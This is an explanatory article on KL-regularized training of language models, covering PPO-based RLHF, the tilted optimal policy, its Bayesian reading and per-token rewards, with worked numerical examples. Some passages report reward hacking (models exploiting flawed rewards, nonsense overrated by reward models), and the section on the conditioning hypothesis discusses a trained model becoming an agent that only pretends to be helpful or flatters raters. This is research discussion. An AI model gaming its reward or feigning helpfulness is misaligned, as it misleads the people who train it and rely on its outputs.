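# KL-regularized objectives in language-model training: PPO-based RLHF, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning for reasoning

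## Reward, reference policy and KL penalty

Developers of large language models usually train them further after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm makes the highly rated ones more likely. A KL-regularized objective for this training combines the average score with a penalty that grows as the model departs from a fixed earlier model. The departure is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that such penalties are older than large language models, and that researchers were already using one to fine-tune sequence-generating models in 2017.

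Three families of methods optimize this objective or derive from it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores responses with a second model trained to predict human preferences, and in its classical form it uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to raise those scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now the main way to train reasoning models, scores each answer with a program that checks whether it is right.

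### Responses, rewards and the reference

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces a response by sampling a token, appending it and repeating until an end marker appears. The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy, written π, is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the natural action is the whole response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this is much simpler than the usual setting, in which an action such as a robot's move changes the situation in which it must act next. In the standard set-up for language models, a response does not affect the next prompt, and the reward comes once, for the full text.

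The reward r(x, y) is a single number, which the reward model computes in RLHF. In RLVR, it can come from a simple rule. For example, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes a checker that extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response and returns 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. If training maximizes only the average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on C and earns 2, because any probability left on A or B lowers the average. The best policy would be the same if C's reward were 1.001. This is harmless if the rewards are exactly right, but a learned reward model only approximates what people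 want, and a scoring error of a thousandth can determine which answer gets all the probability.

The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference policy or π_ref, and penalize departures from it. In RLHF, the reference is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions by imitating sample answers, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives two reasons for staying close to the reference. First, the reference can already write fluently, follow instructions and produce reasonable replies. Second, the reward model was trained on replies similar to the reference's, so its scores are meaningful for replies of that kind. This second reason matters much less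 when a program checks the answers instead. Shah and colleagues add a third reason, which is that the model can otherwise lose abilities from earlier training. The symptoms of over-optimization that Lambert lists are easy to spot: repeated text, sudden switches of language, clumps of special characters, or mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in an absurd answer.

Putting the two terms together gives the objective, for one prompt:

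J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over responses sampled from π, and training averages J over many prompts. The coefficient β is the extra reward needed to offset one more unit of KL divergence from the reference policy. With β = 0 only the reward counts, and with a very large β the policy hardly moves from the reference. For any positive β, an exact formula gives the policy that maximizes J.

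### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL(P‖Q) is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under P and its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Practitioners loosely call it "KL distance", although swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

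Suppose training has moved the three-answer policy partway, to 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on C. Its divergence from the reference is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.3) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or −0.161 + 0 + 0.659 = 0.498 nats. The table compares this divergence with those of the two extremes.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
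|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Part of the way | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.498 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| All on C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.609 | 0.39 | 1.84 |

When β = 1, a policy that always outputs C scores lower on the objective than the untrained reference policy, because it gains 1.3 in reward but incurs a KL penalty of 1.609. When β = 0.1, the penalty is only about 0.161, so the same policy scores well above the reference.

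The objective uses the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over responses from the policy in training. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over responses from the reference, and the two values can differ greatly. For the policy that always produces C, the reverse KL is 1.609 nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the reference produces A half the time and this policy never does.

We can add a fourth answer D, a string of nonsense to which the reference gives a probability of one in a million. If a policy puts half its probability on D and halves the rest, the forward KL is only 0.69 nats, because D rarely appears among the reference's responses. The reverse KL is 6.2 nats. Nonsense that a reward model overrates is the standard hazard of RLHF, and the reverse KL penalizes a policy heavily for producing it. The penalty is rarely infinite, because a language model gives almost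 every token sequence some probability above zero, but it can be enormous for long strings of nonsense.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the customary terms "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL. Forward KL penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to any response the reference supports. Reverse KL penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference, but puts little penalty on leaving out responses the reference supports. Reverse KL worked better in the paper's mathematics experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. The paper's explanation is that forward KL kept the policy's choices more random than was useful for the task. Results from one small model and one training method cannot settle which direction is better in general, and these cover only mathematics, where a single right answer is often enough.

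Minimizing the forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), also trains π to imitate the reference's responses, because the only part that depends on π is the average log-probability it gives them. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) writes out both objectives and splits the forward one into a reward term and a "behavioral cloning" (imitation learning) term. Reverse KL is also more convenient because it needs samples from the current policy, which reinforcement learning generates anyway.

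### From whole responses to tokens

With three answers the sum takes a line of arithmetic. A real model is a distribution over all finite strings, of which there are infinitely many, and as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), nobody should expect an efficient exact method for neural language models. What makes the penalty usable is the chain rule of probability. Let h_t stand for the prompt together with the response up to, but not including, token t. Then π(y | x) is the product of the factors π(y_t | h_t), and the logarithm turns products into sums:

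log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t)]

Averaging both sides over responses from π gives the identity on which every implementation rests:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ Σ_t log [π(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t)] ]

Suppose answer C consists of two tokens and an end marker. The partly trained policy gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.8 and 1, which multiply to 0.6. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 1, which multiply to 0.2. The token log-ratios are 0.405, 0.693 and 0, and their sum, 1.099, is the logarithm of 0.6/0.2.

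Lambert estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model in a few lines of code. The code samples a response from the policy, then runs the finished text once through each model to get the log-probability of every token in the response. It subtracts the reference's log-probabilities from the policy's and sums the differences. This requires keeping a second model in memory and running an extra pass over every response.

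The log-ratio of a single response is a one-sample estimate of the KL divergence. Amini and colleagues stress that this estimate can be negative, although the divergence cannot. For example, training cut the probability of answer A from 0.5 to 0.1, so the log-ratio is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 whenever the policy produces A. The divergence is the expected log-ratio over the policy's responses, and how best to estimate it and its gradient is a separate problem.

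The penalty also depends on the length of the response, because it is a sum over tokens. An average log-ratio of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token reply and 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. The same β can therefore produce a much larger penalty for a reasoning model than for a chatbot, even if both drift equally far per token.

### Three policies and two limits

Besides the current policy π and the reference π_ref, most practical algorithms involve a third model, the sampling policy π_old. Generating responses is slow, so a trainer generates a large batch and takes one or more gradient steps on it before generating another. π_old is the copy of the policy that generated the batch, and the current policy differs from it after the first gradient step. Each new batch comes from an updated copy, so π_old stays close to the current policy throughout training, while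 π_ref normally stays fixed. Lambert warns that code and papers on PPO sometimes call the sampling policy the "reference".

PPO limits the distance from π_old. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the ratio ρ between an action's probability under π and its probability under π_old, and from its advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action did than expected. The algorithm then maximizes the average of

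min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip confines ρ to the interval between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε at 0.2, say. For an action with a positive advantage, the expression rises with ρ up to 1.2 and is flat beyond that. Further increases earn nothing. For a negative advantage, it goes flat once ρ has fallen below 0.8. If ρ has moved in the harmful direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the pressure to correct it remains.

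The clip removes the incentive to move the policy further on the current batch, but a large gradient step can still overshoot the interval. More important here, the clip only measures change from the policy that produced the current batch, so small changes can add up over many rounds. If we treat answer C as one action and every round raises its probability by the full 20 per cent, that probability goes from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.288, and reaches 0.86 by the eighth round. In the ninth it can reach 1. Every round stays within the clip's interval, yet the policy ends up where pure reward maximization leads. The KL penalty depends on where the policy is relative to the reference, regardless of how many rounds it took to get there. When all probability is on C, the penalty is 1.609β.

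PPO's own KL penalty is easily confused with the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Schulman and colleagues tested it as an alternative to clipping, but they measured it from π_old, so it also resets to zero with each new batch. They compared the methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, the best KL variant 0.74, and the version with neither −0.39. These results concern the size of single updates in robot control and don't show whether a language model should stay near its starting point.

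Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a PPO variant common in reasoning work, uses all three policies in its objective. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt from π_old, computes each response's advantage relative to the rest of the group, clips the ratio of π to π_old, and subtracts β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The clip range and β can be set independently.

The clip's effect depends on how many gradient steps the trainer takes per batch. If it takes only one, π and π_old are identical when the algorithm computes that step, so every ratio equals 1 and the clip has no effect. Lambert reports that language-model trainers often run PPO and GRPO this way, which leaves the KL penalty as the main restraint. But DAPO, a modified GRPO for reasoning models, takes 16 gradient steps per batch. The open Tülu 3 recipe used four PPO update iterations per batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion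 parameters but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable. Many reasoning recipes have since dropped the KL penalty against the reference policy. According to Lambert, the restraints getting the most attention in 2026 in training for long tool-using tasks are those that limit drift from the sampling policy.

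## The optimal policy and its Bayesian reading

For any positive β, exactly one policy maximizes J. To obtain it, multiply each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This policy is the tilted distribution, which shifts the reference's probabilities towards responses with high rewards. The formula leaves out the prompt x, which stays fixed, but every prompt has its own π* and Z.

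### Deriving the formula

The proof needs only a few lines of algebra. The KL penalty is already an average over the policy's responses, so it fits inside the same average as the reward:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β log (π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

Taking β outside and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) merges everything into one logarithm:

J(π) = β E_π[ log ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ) ]

By the definition of π*, the numerator equals Z π*(y). The constant log Z then comes out of the average, and what remains, the average of log(π*/π) over responses from π, is −KL(π ‖ π*). The result is

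J(π) = β [ log Z − KL(π ‖ π*) ]

Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, its score is β log Z, and a policy that scores higher on J is closer to π* in reverse KL. The KL penalty in J, by contrast, measures divergence from the reference policy.

The argument requires that Z is finite, which holds whenever rewards have an upper limit, and that π can be any distribution. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case the optimum is the closest distribution it can represent.

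Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × exp( (r(y) − r(y′))/β )

Each extra point of reward therefore multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by exp(1/β). Adding the same constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward. DPO builds on solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy.

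### Solving the three-answer example

Answers A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. The weights add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each by Z gives the policy in the second row below.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference | J = β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
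| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 1.972 | 1.468 | 1.605 |

At β = 10, the policy barely differs from the reference. At β = 0.25, it almost always answers C. At β = 1, the probability of answer B falls slightly, even though its reward is above the reference's average of 0.7, because its multiplier of 2.718 is slightly below the average multiplier Z.

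The identity also explains the scores of other policies. The partly trained policy from earlier, with probabilities of 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on C, scored 1.002 at β = 1. Its divergence from π* is 0.025 nats, and subtracting this from π*'s score of 1.027 gives 1.002. The policy that always answers C has a divergence of 0.637 nats from π*, so it scores 0.39.

At the optimum, the reward minus β log(π*/π_ref) is the same for every answer. At β = 1 it is 1.027 for all three. A has a reward of 0, but the log term adds 1.027 because A is less likely than under the reference. C is more likely than under the reference, so the log term subtracts 0.973 from its reward of 2. Because the values are equal, moving a little probability from one answer to another would not increase the objective.

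A low reference probability protects against only a limited amount of reward error. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 10 to D, the string of nonsense that the reference produces once in a million times. At β = 1, D's weight is 0.000001 × exp(10), or about 0.022, and the optimal policy produces it 0.8 per cent of the time. At β = 0.5, its weight is about 485, and the optimal policy produces it 97 per cent of the time. Both policies are exact optima of their objectives. D's low reference probability offsets a reward error of at most β × 13.8.

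A language model has to turn this distribution over whole responses into choices of single tokens. Let Z(h) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might finish a text that begins with h. The optimal probability of token y_t is then

π*(y_t | h_t) = π_ref(y_t | h_t) × Z(h_t, y_t) / Z(h_t)

Suppose A and B begin with the same token and C with a different one. The reference gives the shared token a probability of 0.8. At β = 1, the average multiplier is 1.644 after the shared token and 7.389 after C's first token. The shared token's probability therefore falls to 0.8 × 1.644/2.793 = 0.471, which is the sum of the new probabilities of A and B. For a real model, the same calculation would require an average over every possible continuation of every candidate token, so training has to approximate the optimum.

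### Roots in control theory

The formula comes from work on steering physical systems. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered a system that moves randomly between states if left alone. The controller changes the probabilities of these moves and incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. In most control problems, finding the best action means solving a difficult nonlinear equation that links the value of each state to the values of the states after it. With the KL penalty, an exponential change of variables makes that equation linear. Todorov (2014) explains in lecture notes that the controller can impose any dynamics, subject to this penalty, as long as it uses only moves that the uncontrolled system could make. This is the same restriction as the rule about responses with zero reference probability.

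Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the KL cost to whole trajectories. Their controller minimizes an expected cost R plus the KL divergence from the uncontrolled dynamics q. They set the derivative with respect to each trajectory's probability to zero, holding the total probability at 1, and obtain the optimal distribution q·exp(−R)/Z, which has cost −log Z. Substituting the reference policy for q and −r/β for R gives π*. For problems with few states, they compute the equivalent of Z(h) by working backwards from the last step. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so there are far too many states for this.

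In one of their examples, the optimal behavior depends strongly on the coefficient λ, which plays the same role as β. Ten hunters move on a grid. A hare is worth 2 and one hunter can catch it, while a stag is worth 10 but requires at least two hunters. At λ = 10, every hunter goes for a hare, because coordinating on a stag would require too large a departure from random movement. At λ = 0.1, all the hunters cooperate to catch stags, except those too far away to arrive in time. In large versions of the game, the expected cost changed abruptly near λ = 1, which Kappen and colleagues compare to a phase transition in physics. The probability of the nonsense answer D also changes sharply, rising from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent as β halves.

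*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the general link between choosing actions and drawing inferences. It adds an imaginary binary variable to each step, which records whether the step was "optimal", and sets the probability that it was to exp(r), where r is the step's reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal then weights trajectories by the exponential of their total reward. Levine grants that this choice of probability can look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first, and defends it by the simple distribution that results. His basic version assumes a uniform prior over actions, which turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus. The language-model version replaces the uniform prior with the reference policy.

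Levine also notes that simple conditioning goes wrong when the environment is random. Assuming a good outcome then also means assuming good luck, so the resulting policy takes large risks for a small chance of a high reward. His variational method fixes this by letting the policy change while keeping the environment's probabilities fixed. The problem doesn't arise when a model writes a single reply, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. It returns if the model calls a search engine or waits for a user's answer partway through.

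### The reference as prior and the reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for understanding KL-regularized training. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each possibility is before the evidence is seen. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each possibility, and renormalizing gives the posterior.

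They begin with the fact that plain reward maximization concentrates all probability on the best-scoring text, which they call distribution collapse. They stress that neither poor exploration nor a faulty reward causes this. Even if a perfect reward identified the best possible text, a model that could write only that text would be a bad language model. They accept that for translation or summarization one might want just the best output, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that some methods produce better answers by comparing many samples. This reply is weakest for tasks where a single right answer is all anyone needs.

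The next step treats the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or less. This is easy to arrange because subtracting a constant from all rewards leaves π* unchanged. In the three-answer example, subtracting 2 makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0. At β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives C a posterior probability of 0.2 × 1 / 0.378 = 0.529, as before. The denominator, 0.378, is the prior probability that a response from the reference policy is "optimal" in Levine's sense.

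Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. It searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior in KL. It does this by maximizing the evidence lower bound, which can never exceed the log probability of the evidence, here log 0.378 = −0.973. The bound for a policy π is its average shifted reward minus its KL from the reference, which is J with β = 1 and the new rewards. The untrained reference reaches −1.3, the partly trained policy reaches −0.998, and π* reaches the limit of −0.973. Training a policy to maximize J is therefore variational inference, and the KL penalty follows from the choice of prior rather than being added as a precaution.

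The algebra is sound, but the word "evidence" can mislead, because nobody observed that any response was optimal. The developer chose exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and any other increasing function of the reward would define a different distribution that could equally be called the posterior. Korbak and colleagues call exponentiation the standard approach and acknowledge that there are others. In some cases the exponentiated reward is literally a probability. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then exp(r) is that probability, and at β = 1 the posterior is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

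The reward models in RLHF rarely produce such a quantity. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to train them, which treats the difference between two responses' rewards as the log-odds that a person prefers the first. A difference of 2, as between C and A, means odds of 7.4 to 1, or a preference rate of 88 per cent. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the reference's odds of C against A by the same factor of 7.4. Exponentiating the reward difference therefore gives the odds of a human preference, but a preference between two texts is still not an observation that either is optimal.

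Even with a meaningful reward, the theory does not determine β. If the reward is taken literally as a log-probability, β should be 1. Setting β = 0.25 raises each likelihood to the fourth power, which is the same as updating four times on one piece of evidence, and β = 0.1 counts it ten times. Developers may have good practical reasons to do that, but those reasons don't come from Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers limited guidance on such settings. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) addresses a related weakness in the general framework. Reinforcement learning deals with systems whose workings are unknown, and the paper proposes a modified method, K-learning, as a more principled treatment of the statistical problem.

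### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues conclude from the Bayesian reading that defining the desired distribution and approximating it are separate problems. They illustrate the first with a chatbot that must never swear. Multiplying the reference probability by 0 for any text with a curse word and by 1 for all other text, then renormalizing, defines the target without a numerical reward. (The paper's formula reverses the 0 and 1, but its explanation makes the intention clear.) Clean replies keep their relative probabilities, so the chatbot should otherwise sound as it did before.

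For the second problem, a developer can train a new model or keep the old one and filter its output. In the three-answer example, the filter can draw an answer from the reference, accept it with probability exp((r − 2)/β), and otherwise draw again. The accepted answers then follow π* exactly. At β = 1 the filter accepts 38 per cent of draws, and at β = 0.25 it accepts 21 per cent. If the only high-reward answer were as rare as D, the filter would need about a million draws per reply. Training does this search once rather than for every reply, but the trained model only approximates π*.

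Separating the target from the optimizer helps diagnose failures. If a model produces the nonsense answer D because the reward model overrates it, the target is wrong, and a better optimizer will make the problem worse. If the model produces A half the time at β = 0.25, the target is fine but training has not reached it. The average reward alone is not enough to distinguish either case from a change in β.

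In practice, though, the choice of algorithm often changes the target as well. Mukobi and colleagues accept the Bayesian account but point out that it derives the training objective without explaining how to optimize it. The reward model scores finished text, and choosing each token is a discrete step, so ordinary gradients cannot pass from the score back to the language model. RLHF uses PPO to get around this. Their replacement, SuperHF, samples a batch of responses to each prompt, for instance 16, and trains the model to imitate the best one, while a second KL term keeps the model near the original. They compared the two methods in hyperparameter sweeps covering 100 runs, with models of about 7 billion parameters. Of the PPO runs, 37 per cent diverged with exploding loss and only 15 per cent ended with a higher reward than they started with, compared with 85 per cent of the SuperHF runs.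 PPO's low success rate probably reflects the settings in the sweep as much as the algorithm itself.

SuperHF's target also differs from π*. Both of its KL terms are forward KL, and their combined minimum is a weighted average of the distribution of selected responses and the original model. In the three-answer example, the best of 16 samples is almost always C, so with equal weights the method converges to about 0.25 on A, 0.15 on B and 0.60 on C. A stays more likely than B despite its lower reward, whereas the tilted distribution at β = 1 reverses their order. The experiment is evidence that a supervised method can replace PPO, but the two methods differ in their target distributions as well as in how they optimize.

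Real training also stops before it reaches its optimum, and the resulting policy need not be optimal for any β. Relative to the reference, the partly trained policy multiplied the odds of B against A by 5 and those of C against A by 15, but a tilted distribution that multiplies the odds by 5 for one point of reward must multiply them by 25 for two. The loss is tiny in this case. The tilted policy with the same KL from the reference, at β ≈ 0.78, has an average reward of 1.504, compared with 1.500 for the partly trained policy. No policy with that KL can have a higher average reward, because it would also have a higher J than the tilted one. A long training run on a large model is not guaranteed to end this close to the best reward for its KL.

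Korbak and colleagues mention one observation from such runs that their account did not explain. The 2022 study *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues, found that the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the reference. The tilted distribution partly explains this. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the reference, a weak tilt raises the average reward by about σ²/β and has a KL of about σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is approximately σ√(2 KL). This formula is exact for tilts of any strength if rewards under the reference are normally distributed. In the three-answer example, σ is 0.78, and the formula gives a gain of 0.63 at β = 1, where the true gain is 0.65. But the formula describes optimal policies at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured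 intermediate policies within single training runs. Explaining why those should follow the same curve requires an analysis of the training algorithm.

### The double dissociation argument

Korbak and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that the method works because it minimizes a divergence, and that reward maximization contributes little to its success. They support this with what they call a double dissociation, a form of argument from neuropsychology in which two patients with opposite impairments show that two abilities are distinct. They argue that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty damages language models, citing loss of fluency or diversity in translation, summarization, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code. They add that divergence minimization works well without reinforcement learning.

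Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced Generative Distributional Control (GDC) in 2021. Like KL-regularized RL, GDC defines a target distribution by reweighting the original model, but it minimizes the forward KL from the target, KL(π* ‖ π). The average is over responses from π* instead of the policy's own, so Korbak and colleagues do not count GDC as reinforcement learning. They report that its results are comparable with those of the KL-regularized method. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which includes the Bayesian paper as a chapter, Korbak concludes that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general.

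The success of GDC shows that a model can learn such a target without maximizing an expected reward. When the target is π*, however, the reward still determines which responses gain probability and by how much, whether the algorithm minimizes forward or reverse KL. For the KL-regularized objective itself, no experiment can distinguish maximizing reward with a penalty from minimizing divergence from π*, because the identity above shows that they are the same function up to a factor of β and a constant.

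Minimizing a divergence also does not prevent collapse by itself. As β approaches zero, π* puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, and a method that matched it perfectly would collapse just as plain reward maximization does. At β = 0.25 the three-answer target is already 97 per cent C. To preserve variety, the target itself must be varied, which depends on the reference, the rewards and β. The reasoning recipes that dropped the penalty also cast doubt on the first half of the argument. Plain reward maximization has a collapsed optimum, but a run that stops early need not reach it, and the examples from 2017 to 2021 cannot establish that every reward and training method leads to degeneration.

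Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reinforcement learning. J becomes an ordinary expected reward if each response earns r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), but this reward depends on the policy's own probabilities and changes as the policy learns. Korbak and colleagues regard this reformulation as artificial and say it gives no reason for choosing this reward over another. Levine counts objectives of the same kind, with a bonus for randomness, as a generalization of reinforcement learning. The two fields have continued to share methods. Korbak's thesis uses a reinforcement learning technique, subtracting a baseline from the reward, to make the gradient estimates of distribution matching less noisy.

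The tilted form also limits what these methods can add. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study a simplified model whose outputs form two clusters, one for an old skill and one for a new one. They note that a method that targets an exponential tilt of a frozen reference can only preserve or reweight the clusters the reference already has. A language model gives nearly every string some probability, so for real systems the limit is practical rather than absolute. A response can be so improbable under the reference that no sensible β makes it common and no feasible number of samples finds it.

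### The conditioning hypothesis

If RLHF updates a prior on evidence, the trained model might still be a predictor of text, now predicting under an extra assumption such as "this reply is helpful". Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it "plausible, but uncertain". They worry that training might instead produce an agent, a system that pursues high reward as a goal and might behave well only as long as that helps it. Their safety plan relies on choosing conditions under which a predictor's output is safe, which would not give the same control over an agent with its own objective.

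Hubinger and colleagues give the result of Korbak and colleagues as one of their main reasons for taking the hypothesis seriously. The pretrained model is the prior, and the KL coefficient sets the strength of the update. A strong penalty makes the update modest, while having no penalty amounts to treating the evidence as certain. If this held in practice, they write, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. They also use the correspondence to suggest reward designs. A developer could ask people how likely an output is to have some property and use the logarithm of their answer as the reward. If that isn't possible, a bounded reward at least limits the size of the update.

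The theorem describes the limit that training would approach, but developers often train without an explicit KL penalty and stop at a chosen KL distance. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the formal result covers this case, though they suspect that the difference may not matter much in practice. They also point out that a reward does not always identify a single condition. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. A reward of 1 if a cat is in the picture corresponds to a clear condition, but a reward for how beautiful people find the picture could correspond to a more beautiful world, to one rater's taste, or to a flatterer who wants the rater's approval.

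Models trained with reinforcement learning also tend to settle on a few high-reward ways of answering, even when others would do equally well. The tilted distribution would keep equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Hubinger and colleagues take this discrepancy as a sign that trained models may depart from the theoretical limit in other ways, some of them more dangerous.

The formula for π* specifies the probabilities of responses but not the computation that produces them. Even a model that matched π* perfectly on every training prompt could therefore be either a predictor or an agent imitating one, and the two could differ on new prompts. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways an agent might arise. Training could strip away most of a predictor and keep only the machinery it used to predict goal-directed people, or it could favor an agent with a simple goal because such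 a goal is easier to encode than a complicated condition on a predictor. They suggest mixing pretraining data into RLHF or adding a KL penalty to preserve the general ability to predict. In RLHF, however, the reference is usually a model that has already learned to imitate an assistant, so the penalty keeps the policy near an assistant's replies, not necessarily near a general predictor of text.

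## The penalty in PPO-based RLHF

Before anyone combined a KL penalty with large language models and human preferences, researchers used one to correct a small music model's faults while preserving the rest of what it had learned. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent neural network on melodies from 30,000 songs. The network predicted the next note well, but the melodies it generated wandered, and 63 per cent of their notes were in passages that repeated one note excessively. The researchers wrote a reward based on textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key. They knew the rules were incomplete, so they kept a frozen copy of the network as a prior and trained a second copy to maximize the rule score minus its KL divergence from the prior.

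They tried three versions, all based on Q-learning, an older reinforcement-learning method, rather than PPO. Two penalized the KL divergence, and the third added the prior's log-probability to the reward. All three cut excessive repetition to almost nothing, and listeners rated their melodies above the original network's. By the end of a fourth run, which used the rules alone, the original network gave the run's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or about 1 in 38 per note. There were 38 notes and other actions to choose from, so the melodies were essentially random as measured by the original network's probabilities.

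In a second experiment, on text strings that encode drug-like molecules, the model exploited flaws in the reward, for example by generating long chains of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues fixed these flaws by adding new terms to the reward.

### From one score to a reward for every token

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with PPO, a large pretrained model and human judgments. They showed people four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and trained a reward model to predict the choice. They then trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write continuations that scored well.

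Each round of such training starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes a response to each, and the reward model reads the finished response and returns one score, r. The trainer then turns each token's log-ratio between the policy and the reference into a reward:

R_t = −β log [π(y_t | h_t) / π_ref(y_t | h_t)], with r(x, y) added at the last token

Here π is the policy that generated the response. By the chain rule, the token rewards add up to r minus β times the log-ratio of the whole response, and the average of this sum is J. Splitting the penalty across tokens leaves the objective unchanged, but it penalizes each departure from the reference at the token where it occurred. The trainer treats the log-ratio as a constant and does not differentiate through it, which affects the gradient of the KL term.

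In the three-answer example, the partly trained policy generates answer C as two tokens and an end marker, with log-ratios of 0.405, 0.693 and 0. At β = 0.1, the token rewards are −0.041, −0.069 and 2, which add up to 1.89. Answer B is as likely as under the reference, so it has no penalty and its total reward is 1. Answer A is less likely than under the reference, so its penalty becomes a bonus and its total reward is 0.16.

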